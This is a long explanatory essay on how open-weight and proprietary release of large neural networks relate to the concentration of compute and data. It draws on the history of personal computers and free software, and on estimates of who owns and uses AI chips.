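# Open and Proprietary Control of Large Neural Networks, and the Concentration of Compute and Data

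## Models, compute and data, and what control over them means

A large neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights or parameters, that it has learned from data. Programmers write the code that does the learning but don't set the weights themselves. These networks run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Building one of the most capable networks, known as frontier models, takes more computing power and data than most organisations can get, and most of the companies that build them keep the weights private. Others publish theirs for anyone to download. How far the published models offset the concentration of resources depends on who can develop advanced models and who can audit them, meaning examine them from outside to check their abilities, their risks and the developer's claims.

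People care about this for reasons that pull in different directions. On competition, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) credits published weights with lowering barriers to entry and countering the concentration of AI in a few rich firms. Scientists want to rerun one another's work, and *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* recommends considering published weights partly because others can retrieve the same model years later, though an exact rerun also depends on software, hardware and settings. Safety cuts both ways. Outsiders can study published weights closely, but nobody can recall them, and the hundred-odd experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) add that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Then there is political power. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, asks: "How can we trust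 one group to govern this technology safely?" (Lambert builds open models and argues for them.)

### From raw text to a finished product

Olmo 3 is a useful example because the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published almost every step of making it. The larger of its two sizes has 32 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's disk.

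In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, code repositories and other sources. To build it, they removed duplicates and converted PDF files to plain text. They then drew from it a training mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens, in which the better documents appear more than once.

Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, so a confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the program moves every weight a small step downhill. In its simplest form the rule is:

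new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

The Olmo team applied a refined version of this rule to batches of 8 million tokens. They stopped training the larger model at 5.5 trillion tokens, a little short of the full mix, after well over 600,000 adjustments to all 32 billion weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the run took about 10²⁴ operations, or FLOP. People in the field call both this work and the machines that do it "compute".

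This long first phase, called pretraining, uses most of the compute. The larger model then went through two shorter phases of about 100 billion tokens each. One used high-quality text with a large share of mathematics, code and question answering, and the other added long documents so that the model could process about 65,000 tokens at once. This produced a base model, which works poorly as an assistant because it simply continues whatever text it receives.

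Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller body of data, made the base model usable. The team trained it first on worked examples of good answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring is easy in mathematics, where a machine can check the result. One branch of this work produced a version that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and another produced a version that answers directly.

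The full training sequence for the reasoning version took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, with 47 days spent on the base model and nine on the rest. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. This covers one run of a recipe the team had already worked out on smaller models and excludes the experiments used to develop it.

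A leading system costs far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with pretraining on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The larger sum also covers data and specialised staff, but that difference is unlikely to explain all of a roughly hundredfold gap.

Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and running the model to get answers is called inference. Each answer takes very little compute compared with training, but the total grows with every request, and it grows faster when models reason at length. Companies usually combine a model with other software before they sell it. ChatGPT, for instance, was a product that combined several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. Other firms can build on a model through an API, which lets their programs send requests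 and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

### Four levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release practices into six levels, from systems that outsiders may not know exist to systems with every component public. Four levels are enough for questions of control, because a chat window and an API both leave the weights with the developer, and a staged release is a way of moving between levels.

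| Level | Example | Use | Run | Modify | Study | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | OpenAI's experimental mathematics model of 2025 | No | No | No | Only what the developer announces | No |
| API only | Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes, on the developer's terms | No | Only if the developer sells fine-tuning | Inputs and outputs | No |
| Open weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes | The weights and inner workings too | No |
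| Weights, code and data | Apertus 1.5 | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes | How training produced the model, too | Yes, with enough compute |

Outsiders know least about the models that developers keep internal. In 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to announce the result. Developers also use such models within their own companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies this internal use as an area where the public and policymakers know especially little about how developers build, safeguard and test their systems.

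Outsiders who use a model through an API do so as customers of the company that provides it. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, can monitor and limit what customers do with Claude Opus 5.5, cut off their access, or replace the model. Researchers can ask the model as many questions as their budget allows, but they cannot inspect its internals to see what produced an answer.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how control changes when a model moves from API access to downloadable weights, because it did so within a fortnight. Its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, released it through an API on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) recorded the price that day as $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, along with a promise to publish the weights by 4 November. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi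 K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The model's abilities had not changed, but anyone who downloads the files can now fine-tune them, within the terms of the licence, and keep that exact version indefinitely, and Moonshot cannot turn it off.

Being able to download a model does not mean being able to run it, though. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a developer makes available from what people can use in practice. It gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, which in early 2025 needed at least $200,000 worth of processors even when compressed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the new model in the "3T" class, meaning about three trillion weights, or roughly seven times as many. People without such machines can rent them or pay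 a company that hosts the model, which makes them customers again, but with a choice of supplier.

Developers often call a release open when it contains little more than the weights, a practice that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) criticises. The fullest releases also include the training code and data. Apertus was developed by two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site offers the model's weights, data, code and methods for others to reproduce. Researchers who have the training data can investigate whether it contained an answer or the model worked the answer out, which is seldom possible to determine from the weights alone.

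Few releases go that far. The European consortium OpenEuroLLM published Prelude 9B on 2 December 2026 with its code, training logs and copies of the weights saved during training, but GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) noted that the data for the last phase was still to come. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) analysed sixteen notable open releases and found that none met the data requirement in the standard definition of open source AI.

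Models move between the levels mostly in one direction, toward wider access. A developer can retire an API model but cannot take back weights that others have copied, sometimes without permission. In early 2023 Meta granted access to the weights of its first LLaMA model case by case, to academic researchers and some others. A week later, the weights had leaked and anyone could download them (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023, *Democratising AI*).

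### Open release and the means of making models

All four levels describe what a developer does with a finished model. People often confuse this with how many organisations could have made the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, yet very few organisations have the chips, data, staff and money to train a model with three trillion weights. Someone who downloads it gains lasting control over one version, but Moonshot still decides whether to make a successor, what data to train it on, and whether to publish it.

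Among recent models released with code and all or most of their data, Prelude has 9 billion weights, Olmo 3 has up to 32 billion, and the largest Apertus has 70 billion. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has 16 billion. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than forty times the size of the largest Apertus. Size is a rough guide to ability, but a decent guide to what a training run demands. In 2023, Solaiman found that more open language models tended to be small, while powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Moonshot has since broken the link between powerful and closed, but the most open models still seem to be small. The organisations that publish everything work at a much smaller scale, probably because it is the scale they can afford.

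*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) attributes the continued concentration of the means of building models to a cycle: firms with compute build better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more data centres. Publishing weights does not obviously break this cycle, because it does not give anyone more compute, though it may draw some customers away from closed developers and gives smaller firms something to build on.

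Seger and colleagues found that companies use the phrase "democratising AI" for four different aims: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, or the say over how it is governed. Sharing models is only one way to spread development, along with providing access to compute, training would-be developers, making tools simpler, and coordinating the work. Their example of coordination is BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand volunteers around the world built over about a year. It is probably the best example of widely shared development so far, but it still depended on French government funding.

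Still, open release and the spread of the means to build models do affect each other. A small firm that could never afford pretraining can fine-tune a published base model for a tiny fraction of the cost. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation, and API access may be enough for that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation spreads existing abilities faster but does not directly advance the best models, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. Open release therefore adds more to the number of developers who can make good models than to the number who can make the best ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) likewise warns against treating open models as a democratic alternative to concentrated power simply because they are open.

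Who can develop advanced models depends mainly on who holds the means, though releasing a model helps a little. Who can audit them depends first on access, because a university cannot inspect weights it cannot obtain, however many chips it has. But auditors need means as well. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* frames the test as whether universities and public-interest researchers keep enough capacity to check claims without relying on the firms under evaluation. A laboratory that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro but has no hardware large enough to run it fails this test, at least until it can afford to rent some.

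## How personal computers and free software spread control of computing

In the 1960s almost everyone who used a computer used one that belonged to someone else. IBM, the dominant manufacturer, leased room-sized machines called mainframes by the month to companies, government agencies and universities. By the early 1990s one person could own a computer outright, add parts from competing makers, and run an operating system (the program that manages the machine and runs other programs) that anyone could read and change. This shift is the obvious precedent for the hope that open models will reduce the control held by a few AI companies, but whether it applies depends on what caused it.

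### From rented mainframes to a $397 kit

In April 1964, IBM announced the System/360, a family of mainframes that could all run the same programs. Salem Press' *IBM System 360 Announcement* reprints the original text. Rent ranged from $2,700 a month for a basic configuration to $115,000 a month for a typical large one, and the purchase price ranged from $133,000 to $5.5 million. Sponsor (1964), an advertising trade magazine, reported the same prices as good news because agencies that had found computers too expensive might now be able to afford one.

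Most users never touched the computer. They handed a deck of punched cards to an operator and came back later for the printout. Time sharing improved on this by having the computer serve many terminals in turn, a fraction of a second each, so that everyone seemed to have it to themselves. But the computer's owner still decided who got an account, what they could run and what they paid.

Competitors did enter this market. Because the whole family accepted the same equipment, another company could work out the connections and sell a cheaper compatible memory unit. *IBM System/360 Models 22-195*, a trade reference report from about ten years after the launch, gave an industry estimate of more than 33,000 machines shipped. Enough of them were still running to support leasing companies, independent software houses, and makers of compatible memory and peripherals. Copying was therefore already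 spreading business among firms in the mainframe era, but it did little for individuals, who didn't own mainframes.

Minicomputers brought the price of a computer down to what a laboratory or factory could pay. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) priced its PDP-8 at $18,000 in 1965, compared with $28,000 for the older PDP-5, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Price is Right*. The PDP-8 was small enough for a DEC saleswoman to carry one in the back seat of a Volkswagen Beetle. Its jobs included running the scoreboard at Boston's baseball park and monitoring instruments in an operating room, according to the museum's *DEC's Blockbuster*. IBM also competed at the low end, announcing the desk-sized 1130 in February 1965 as its first computer to rent for under $1,000 a month (IBM, 1965). By 1970 a later version of DEC's machine, the PDP-8/e, cost $6,500, which was still about two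 thirds of what a typical American family earned in a year.

The microprocessor closed the rest of the gap. It puts a computer's whole central processing unit on one chip, which a factory can turn out by the thousand. In January 1975 the magazine *Popular Electronics* put a computer built around Intel's 8080 microprocessor on its cover. Its designers, Roberts and Yates (1975), in *Altair 8800*, offered the complete kit for $397, or an assembled machine for $498, through a small Albuquerque company called MITS. (The Computer History Museum's *Altair 8800* page lists $439 and $621, which are probably later prices.)

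| Machine | Year | Price | What the price covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1964 | $2,700 to $115,000 a month, or $133,000 to $5.5 million to buy | Basic to large mainframe configurations | Salem Press |
| IBM 1130 | 1965 | From $695 a month | A desk-sized machine for individual engineers and scientists | IBM |
| DEC PDP-8 | 1965 | $18,000 | A general-purpose minicomputer | Computer History Museum |
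| DEC PDP-8/e | 1970 | $6,500 | A later model that ran the same software | Computer History Museum |
| Altair 8800 | 1975 | $397 as a kit, $498 assembled | Processor, 256 bytes of memory, case, switches and power supply | Roberts and Yates |

The cheapest System/360 cost about 335 times as much to buy as an Altair kit, and adjusting for inflation widens the gap, since consumer prices rose by roughly 70% between the two dates. The Altair buyer got much less for the money, and Roberts and Yates overstated the machine's capabilities when they wrote that it could compete with commercial minicomputers. The owner of a basic machine entered programs by flipping switches on the front panel and read the results from rows of lights. A keyboard and printer could cost more than the computer; a year later, a dealer advertising to hobbyists asked at least $600 for a rebuilt teletype. Still, the Altair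 was a complete computer that a person with an ordinary wage could own.

The Altair was also easy to extend. The processor, memory and everything else connected through a bus, a shared set of 100 lines. The case had room for 17 more boards, and any board that followed a few rules would work in any slot. MITS mailed the diagrams and the list of bus connections to anyone who sent a large envelope with 40 cents' postage. Other companies soon sold boards for the Altair, and some built complete computers around the same bus.

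This happened, for example, at the Homebrew Computer Club, a group of hobbyists near San Francisco. It first met on 5 March 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *Homebrew Computer Club newsletters*, and within a year attendance had grown from about thirty to over three hundred. The club's January 1976 newsletter printed a count of members' working machines (Homebrew Computer Club, 1976). The figures add up to 70, of which 29 were Altairs and most of the rest used a variety of other processors or designs. Another 28 were under construction. The same issue included a corrected circuit for storing programs on cassette tape, sent in by an engineer who was about to sell the finished module for $50 to $60 and didn't mind if readers built their own. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak showed the club their Apple I, which sold for $666.66 without a power supply, keyboard, storage or display,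 according to the Computer History Museum's *The Homebrew Computer Club*.

The members could not make their own chips, though. In January 1976 customers were still waiting for a video board due the previous month, because its maker could not get enough of one component. Personal computing spread the design and assembly of computers widely, but a small number of semiconductor companies still made the parts. It helped that those companies sold single chips to anybody.

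### The IBM PC and its clones

IBM entered this market in August 1981 with the Personal Computer, priced from $1,565. Its engineers had about a year to develop it, too little time to design everything in-house, so they bought most of the parts from other companies. Intel supplied the processor, and Microsoft, then a small firm that mainly sold programming languages, supplied the operating system. IBM also published the circuit diagrams so that others could make add-on boards and write programs.

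The main piece IBM kept was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program on a chip that starts the computer and passes requests between software and devices such as the keyboard and disks. Many programs relied on its exact behavior, so a competing machine needed a BIOS that behaved the same way. IBM had printed the full code in a technical manual, but it held the copyright. In 1983, in a case Apple brought against a maker of Apple II copies, a US appeals court confirmed that copyright protects such built-in code.

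Copyright protects the text of a program but lets others write a different program that does the same job. IBM's rivals used this to copy the function of its BIOS through a "clean room" procedure. One group of engineers studied the BIOS and wrote a specification listing the inputs and required outputs for each request a program could make. A second group, who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new BIOS from the specification alone, so IBM could not easily accuse them of copying. Each company then ran existing software on its new BIOS and corrected whatever behaved differently.

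Compaq used this method for a portable computer that it announced in November 1982. In 1984 Phoenix Technologies began licensing a rewritten BIOS to other manufacturers. A small firm could then buy every important part of a PC on the open market and sell a machine that ran nearly all of IBM's software. IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a new bus that others could use only under licence. A group of competitors agreed on their own bus and kept selling clones.

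### Software becomes a product

Software had been moving in the opposite direction. Through most of the 1960s, IBM included its programs and its engineers' help in the price of the machine. Customers often received the source code, the version of a program that people write and read, and traded improvements with one another. In June 1969, five months after the US government sued it for monopolising the computer market, IBM announced that it would charge separately for much of its software and services.

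The decision made it easier for independent companies to sell software, because they no longer had to compete with programs that came free with the hardware. It also gave sellers a reason to hide their source code. Before a program runs, a compiler usually translates its source code into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. A seller can ship only the machine code, which works normally but lacks the names, comments and structure that made the program easy to understand, so changing it is slow and difficult.

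Hobbyists went on sharing software regardless. Bill Gates had written a version of the BASIC programming language for the Altair with Paul Allen and Monte Davidoff. In *An Open Letter to Hobbyists*, Gates (1976) famously complained that fewer than 10% of Altair owners had paid for it and that the royalties came to less than $2 for each hour of work. He accused most hobbyists of theft and asked, "Who can afford to do professional work for nothing?" Gates had an obvious interest in the matter, and nobody audited his figures, but the question was fair. He and his partners had developed this first important program for a cheap computer on an expensive one, a large shared machine at Harvard. He valued the computer time alone at more than $40,000, about the price of a hundred Altair kits.

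The newsletter that printed Gates's letter also told readers about Tiny BASIC, a cut-down version of the language. For $3, the People's Computer Company, a Californian group, would send three issues of instructions for writing your own. The editor warned that this would take time. Tiny BASIC was a real alternative because it was small enough for one enthusiast to write, but it left open the question of who would write large programs.

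Richard Stallman was a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, where people had shared code freely until, by his account, commercial secrecy took over. In September 1983 he announced a plan to write a complete free replacement for Unix, an operating system that AT&T licensed and whose source code cost more than most businesses would pay. He called the replacement GNU, for "GNU's Not Unix". A longer statement of the plan followed in March 1985, according to the GNU Project's *Overview of the GNU System*.

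In *The GNU Manifesto*, Stallman explained how volunteers could build a whole operating system. He conceded that part-time work by scattered contributors was normally very hard to coordinate, because the pieces would not fit together. Replacing Unix was an exception, because Unix consisted of hundreds of small, separately documented utility programs, and compatibility with Unix already fixed how most of them had to connect. A volunteer could rewrite one utility, put it in place of the original on a working Unix system, and see whether everything still ran. The clone makers were doing much the same with the BIOS. Only the kernel, the central program that shares the hardware among all the others, would need a small, close-knit team, he thought.

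He already had a text editor, a debugger and about 35 utilities, and he planned to adopt existing free programs for typesetting and displaying windows. He also asked manufacturers to donate computers that were suitable for a residential area and needed no sophisticated cooling or power, because people would be writing the operating system at home.

Stallman argued that programmers could make a living by teaching, supporting software and adapting it to new hardware, though they would earn less than before. He pointed to the MIT lab, where some of the world's best programmers had worked for years on modest pay, but admitted that most of them had left when companies offered them a lot more for the same work. The lab is therefore evidence for Gates's side too, since it shows that people will write excellent software for little money, but that a project relying on this can lose them.

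### Four freedoms and copyleft

The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines free software by four freedoms, numbered from zero:

- Freedom 0: to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute modified versions.

"Free" here refers to liberty, and a free program may cost money. Freedoms 1 and 3 depend on having the source code, which the definition describes as the "preferred form of the program for making changes in". Deliberately scrambled code does not count as source. Publishing a device's code is also not enough if the device runs only the manufacturer's version, because the owner can then read the program but not change it.

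A programmer could grant all four freedoms by giving up copyright altogether. The trouble, as the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains, is that a company could then alter the program and sell the result as a proprietary product, and its customers would have none of the freedoms that the author intended. Copyleft prevents this by using copyright against its usual purpose:

1. The author keeps the copyright, so that nobody may copy or modify the program without permission.
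2. The author gives everyone that permission in a licence, on one condition: whoever distributes the program, changed or unchanged, must pass it on under the same licence and make the source code available.
3. Somebody improves the program and distributes the new version. The condition applies, so those who receive it get the improved source and the same rights.
4. If that person withholds the source, they have broken the condition and lost their permission. Distributing the program is now ordinary copyright infringement, and the author can sue.

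The condition takes effect only on distribution, so it does not apply to people who change a program and keep their version to themselves. The most widely used licence of this type is the GNU General Public License (GPL).

The GNU Project credits copyleft with bringing in contributions that employers would otherwise have kept. By its account, when a company wants to sell a programmer's improved version of a GPL program as its own and learns that this is illegal, it usually releases the work rather than throw it away. The project cites the GNU C++ compiler as an example, but it bases "usually" on its own impression rather than a count. Plenty of successful free programs, including the Apache web server and the BSD versions of Unix, use licences that let companies keep their changes private, so copyleft can't be essential to wide sharing, though it does stop a company from closing off a program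 that others have built.

By 1991 GNU had most of an operating system but no working kernel. That August Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, announced one he was writing as a hobby. He wrote it for clones of IBM's PC with Intel's 386 processor, so free software could run on cheap copies of a commercial machine. Torvalds put the kernel, Linux, under the GPL in 1992, and together with the GNU programs it made a complete free system.

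Work on Linux also turned out to be easier to divide than Stallman had expected for a kernel. Much of Linux consists of drivers, separate pieces of code for particular devices, and someone who owns a device can write its driver without understanding the rest. Corbet, Kroah-Hartman and McPherson (2012), in *Linux Kernel Development*, described it as one of the largest cooperative software projects ever attempted, with a new release every two to three months. The source had grown to 41.6 million lines by 1 November 2026, after a record 19,671 changes since the previous version (Slashdot, *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History*, 2026). Torvalds thought AI coding tools might be only part of the reason for the record. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, wrote that developers also want their work in this version because they expect it to get long-term support.

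After Netscape said in January 1998 that it would publish the code of its web browser, a group of programmers adopted the term "open source" because they thought it would appeal to businesses more than "free software" did. They founded the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of the term and approves licences. The GNU Project acknowledges that the two terms cover nearly the same programs in practice, but it objects to promoting free software merely as a better way to write software, because it regards users' control of their own computing as a matter of justice.

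### Five conditions that let control spread

The four freedoms are permissions. The GNU Project says freedom 0 means only that nobody forbids or stops you from running a program, not that the program will work in your circumstances. A person with no computer has all four freedoms but cannot use them. For control to spread in practice, people also needed the means to use these freedoms, and the history above suggests five conditions that provided those means.

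1. One person or a small firm could afford a complete machine. The Altair met this condition in 1975, barely, and the PC clones met it comfortably ten years later.

2. Rivals could copy parts and interfaces. Board makers used the Altair's bus, Compaq and Phoenix imitated the BIOS, and GNU volunteers imitated the Unix utilities. In each case the newcomers matched the way a component connected to the rest and built the inside themselves.

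3. Source code was all one needed to rebuild a program. Strictly, one also needed a compiler, but GNU published the source of that too. Somebody with the files could reproduce the program, check that it matched its source, and change any part of it.

4. Rebuilding was cheap. The expensive part of a program is the thinking, which the source code already contains. Compiling takes an ordinary computer minutes or hours and costs a little electricity, so a mistake means only another attempt. As the GNU Project points out, software is much easier to copy and change than chairs, sandwiches or gasoline.

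5. Many contributors could divide the work. Clear interfaces meant that hundreds of people could write separate pieces without constant discussion, and test each piece on its own.

These five conditions are inferred from two connected histories, so they are better treated as a checklist than as a law. Not all of them were necessary in every case. Compaq, for example, cloned the PC without the right to reuse IBM's source code. But a missing condition usually limited how far control spread. Mainframe customers in the 1970s could choose among compatible parts (condition 2), but without condition 1, only organisations with mainframes had that choice. The same five conditions can help assess whether control of neural networks will spread as control of personal computers did.

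### How central control came back

When other manufacturers cloned the PC, IBM lost control of the machine, and much of that control passed to two of its suppliers, Microsoft and Intel. Microsoft had kept the right to sell its operating system to other manufacturers, and every clone maker needed it. Nearly all of them also needed Intel's processors. In 1999 a US federal judge found that Microsoft had held more than 90% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs in every year of the previous decade.

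The judge explained that software companies wrote for the operating system with the most users, which then attracted more users because it had the most software. A competitor would have had to imitate thousands of Windows functions that existing programs relied on, while Microsoft kept adding more. Unlike the BIOS, Windows was too large and changed too often to copy. Intel faced one persistent imitator, AMD, which had a licence to make Intel's early processors because IBM had insisted on a second supplier. When Intel would not share its 386 design, AMD spent years in legal disputes and released its own version only in 1991. So condition 2 held for most of the PC but failed, or nearly failed, for the two components that earned the most money.

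Free software stayed legally open, but company employees took over much of its development. A student started Linux, and 25 years later the Linux Foundation's *The Top 10 Developers and Companies Contributing to the Linux Kernel* described the project as the work of thousands of developers employed by hundreds of companies. In version 6.19, from early 2026, developers known to be working without an employer's backing contributed 3.9% of the changes, and people whose employer, if any, was unknown contributed another 9.8%. Intel's staff contributed 11.1%. The ten largest corporate contributors, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, contributed about half.

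How much this matters depends on the meaning of control. No single company comes close to a majority, the GPL prevents any of them from closing the code, and anyone who dislikes the project's direction can copy all 41.6 million lines and start a separate version. But they would have to find people to maintain it, and companies largely determine what gets done on the existing project because they pay for the work they need.

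Cloud computing weakened copyleft. A company can improve a GPL program and run it on its own servers for customers who connect over the internet. Because those customers never receive a copy, the company has not distributed the program and may keep its improvements secret. The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) was written to close this gap. *Reading AGPL* (2021), a guide to the license for newcomers, quotes the preamble's statement that the ordinary GPL permits this practice. The AGPL adds one requirement, that anyone who offers a modified program to the public from a server must also offer its source to the people using it.

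The Open Source Initiative approved the licence in March 2008, over some objections. A critic in the mailing-list thread *Affero Licence/AGPL* noted that US copyright law allows the owner of a copy of a program to adapt it for use on a machine, and doubted that a licence could restrict this. A more practical weakness is that the licence's wording covers only those who modify the program. A cloud company that runs an unmodified AGPL database and builds its own billing, backup and scaling software around it need not publish that software.

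The database company MongoDB ran into this problem. Its product was under the AGPL until October 2018, when the company switched to a licence of its own. The new licence requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the source code of practically everything that runs the service. The Open Source Initiative does not recognise it as an open-source licence. Three months after the switch, Amazon launched a database service that accepts the same commands as MongoDB but runs Amazon's own code. Compaq had copied IBM's interface in the same way, but Amazon was far larger than the company it imitated.

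Even a perfect version of the AGPL would leave users with less control than a PC owner has. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* concedes that having the source of a program on someone else's server gives users no control over the computing done there, and does not reveal what other software on the server may be examining or changing their data. The project sees no way to fix this through a licence and advises people to refuse such services, but most businesses have ignored that advice. These businesses still have more control than IBM's customers had in 1964. A firm that rents a server to run Linux can usually move the same software to another host or to its own machine, because it can get the code and afford the hardware.

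## Compute: who owns the chips, who uses them, and why scale matters

Two of the five conditions that spread control of earlier computing were an affordable machine and cheap rebuilding. Training a frontier model meets neither, and a rough calculation shows how far it falls short.

### The arithmetic of a training run

For every token in the training data, the network multiplies each weight it uses by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out the slope of the loss for each weight takes about four more. Hence the rule of thumb already applied to Olmo 3:

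training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule leaves out some computation, mainly the comparisons between tokens in long texts, but it is close enough for planning. It counts only active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. Many recent models divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and send each token through just a few of them, so the active parameters can be a small fraction of the total.

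Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. It needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Suppose it achieves 40% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. One H100 would then need 3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 950 years. (Forty per cent is a good rate. The Olmo team's published figures imply about a quarter.)

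Developers get around this by splitting the work across many chips. Ten thousand H100s would finish in about five weeks if each kept up the same rate, and would cost about $17 million at the $2 per processor-hour that the Olmo team assumed. Most university departments could not afford that, but a well-funded start-up could. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost roughly $700 million on the same assumptions. Larger runs may well exist, because developers of closed models now disclose so little. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

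Developers pay these bills because larger networks trained on more data make smaller prediction errors, and the improvement has been regular enough to forecast from small training runs. But each further cut in error by the same proportion requires multiplying the compute again, so staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive.

The final run is also only part of the cost. Researchers first test changes to the data, the network's design and the training recipe on smaller models, and discard most of them. A note in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments of this kind, and that other labs show the same pattern. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research and training compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That would pay for more than 400 runs the size of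 the example above. A lab with more chips can therefore run more experiments as well as train bigger models. Labs that follow can skip some of the failed experiments, which is one reason poorer labs can keep up better than you would expect from their budgets.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

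No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses sales to estimate who owns them. It estimates how many chips each maker has delivered, mostly from reported revenue, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It converts different chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because many inputs are uncertain, the report draws each one at random from a plausible range, repeats the calculation many times, and gives the median, with the middle 90% of results as the uncertainty range.

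This leaves plenty of room for error. For some chips, peak speed on paper is a poor guide to speed in practice. The data also omit chips smuggled into China and assign a sizeable minority of the total to "other" buyers. Estimates of the hyperscalers' purchases before 2024 are less reliable than later ones, so the eight-point rise is less certain than the finding that the five own most of the chips.

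### Who uses them

Owning chips is different from using them. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and sells access to Google's own models. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI therefore separately estimates how much compute each of five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

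| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent company |
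| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its parent company |

The evidence behind these rows varies a lot in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling, divided the capacity by the power each type of chip and its server draws, and converted the result into H100-equivalents. As a check, it repeated the estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the power-based estimate.

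Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate its rival's capacity. But the figure may instead be too high, because Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's, while by the memo's figures it had about three quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

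For Google DeepMind, the researchers started with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumed that 69% were operating, and assigned 46% of those to DeepMind. The 46% share is largely a judgement and could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. They describe their corresponding assumption for Meta as "pretty rough". The ranking in the table is therefore much less reliable than the general finding that each of these developers has at least several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

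### Do a few labs already hold most of the compute?

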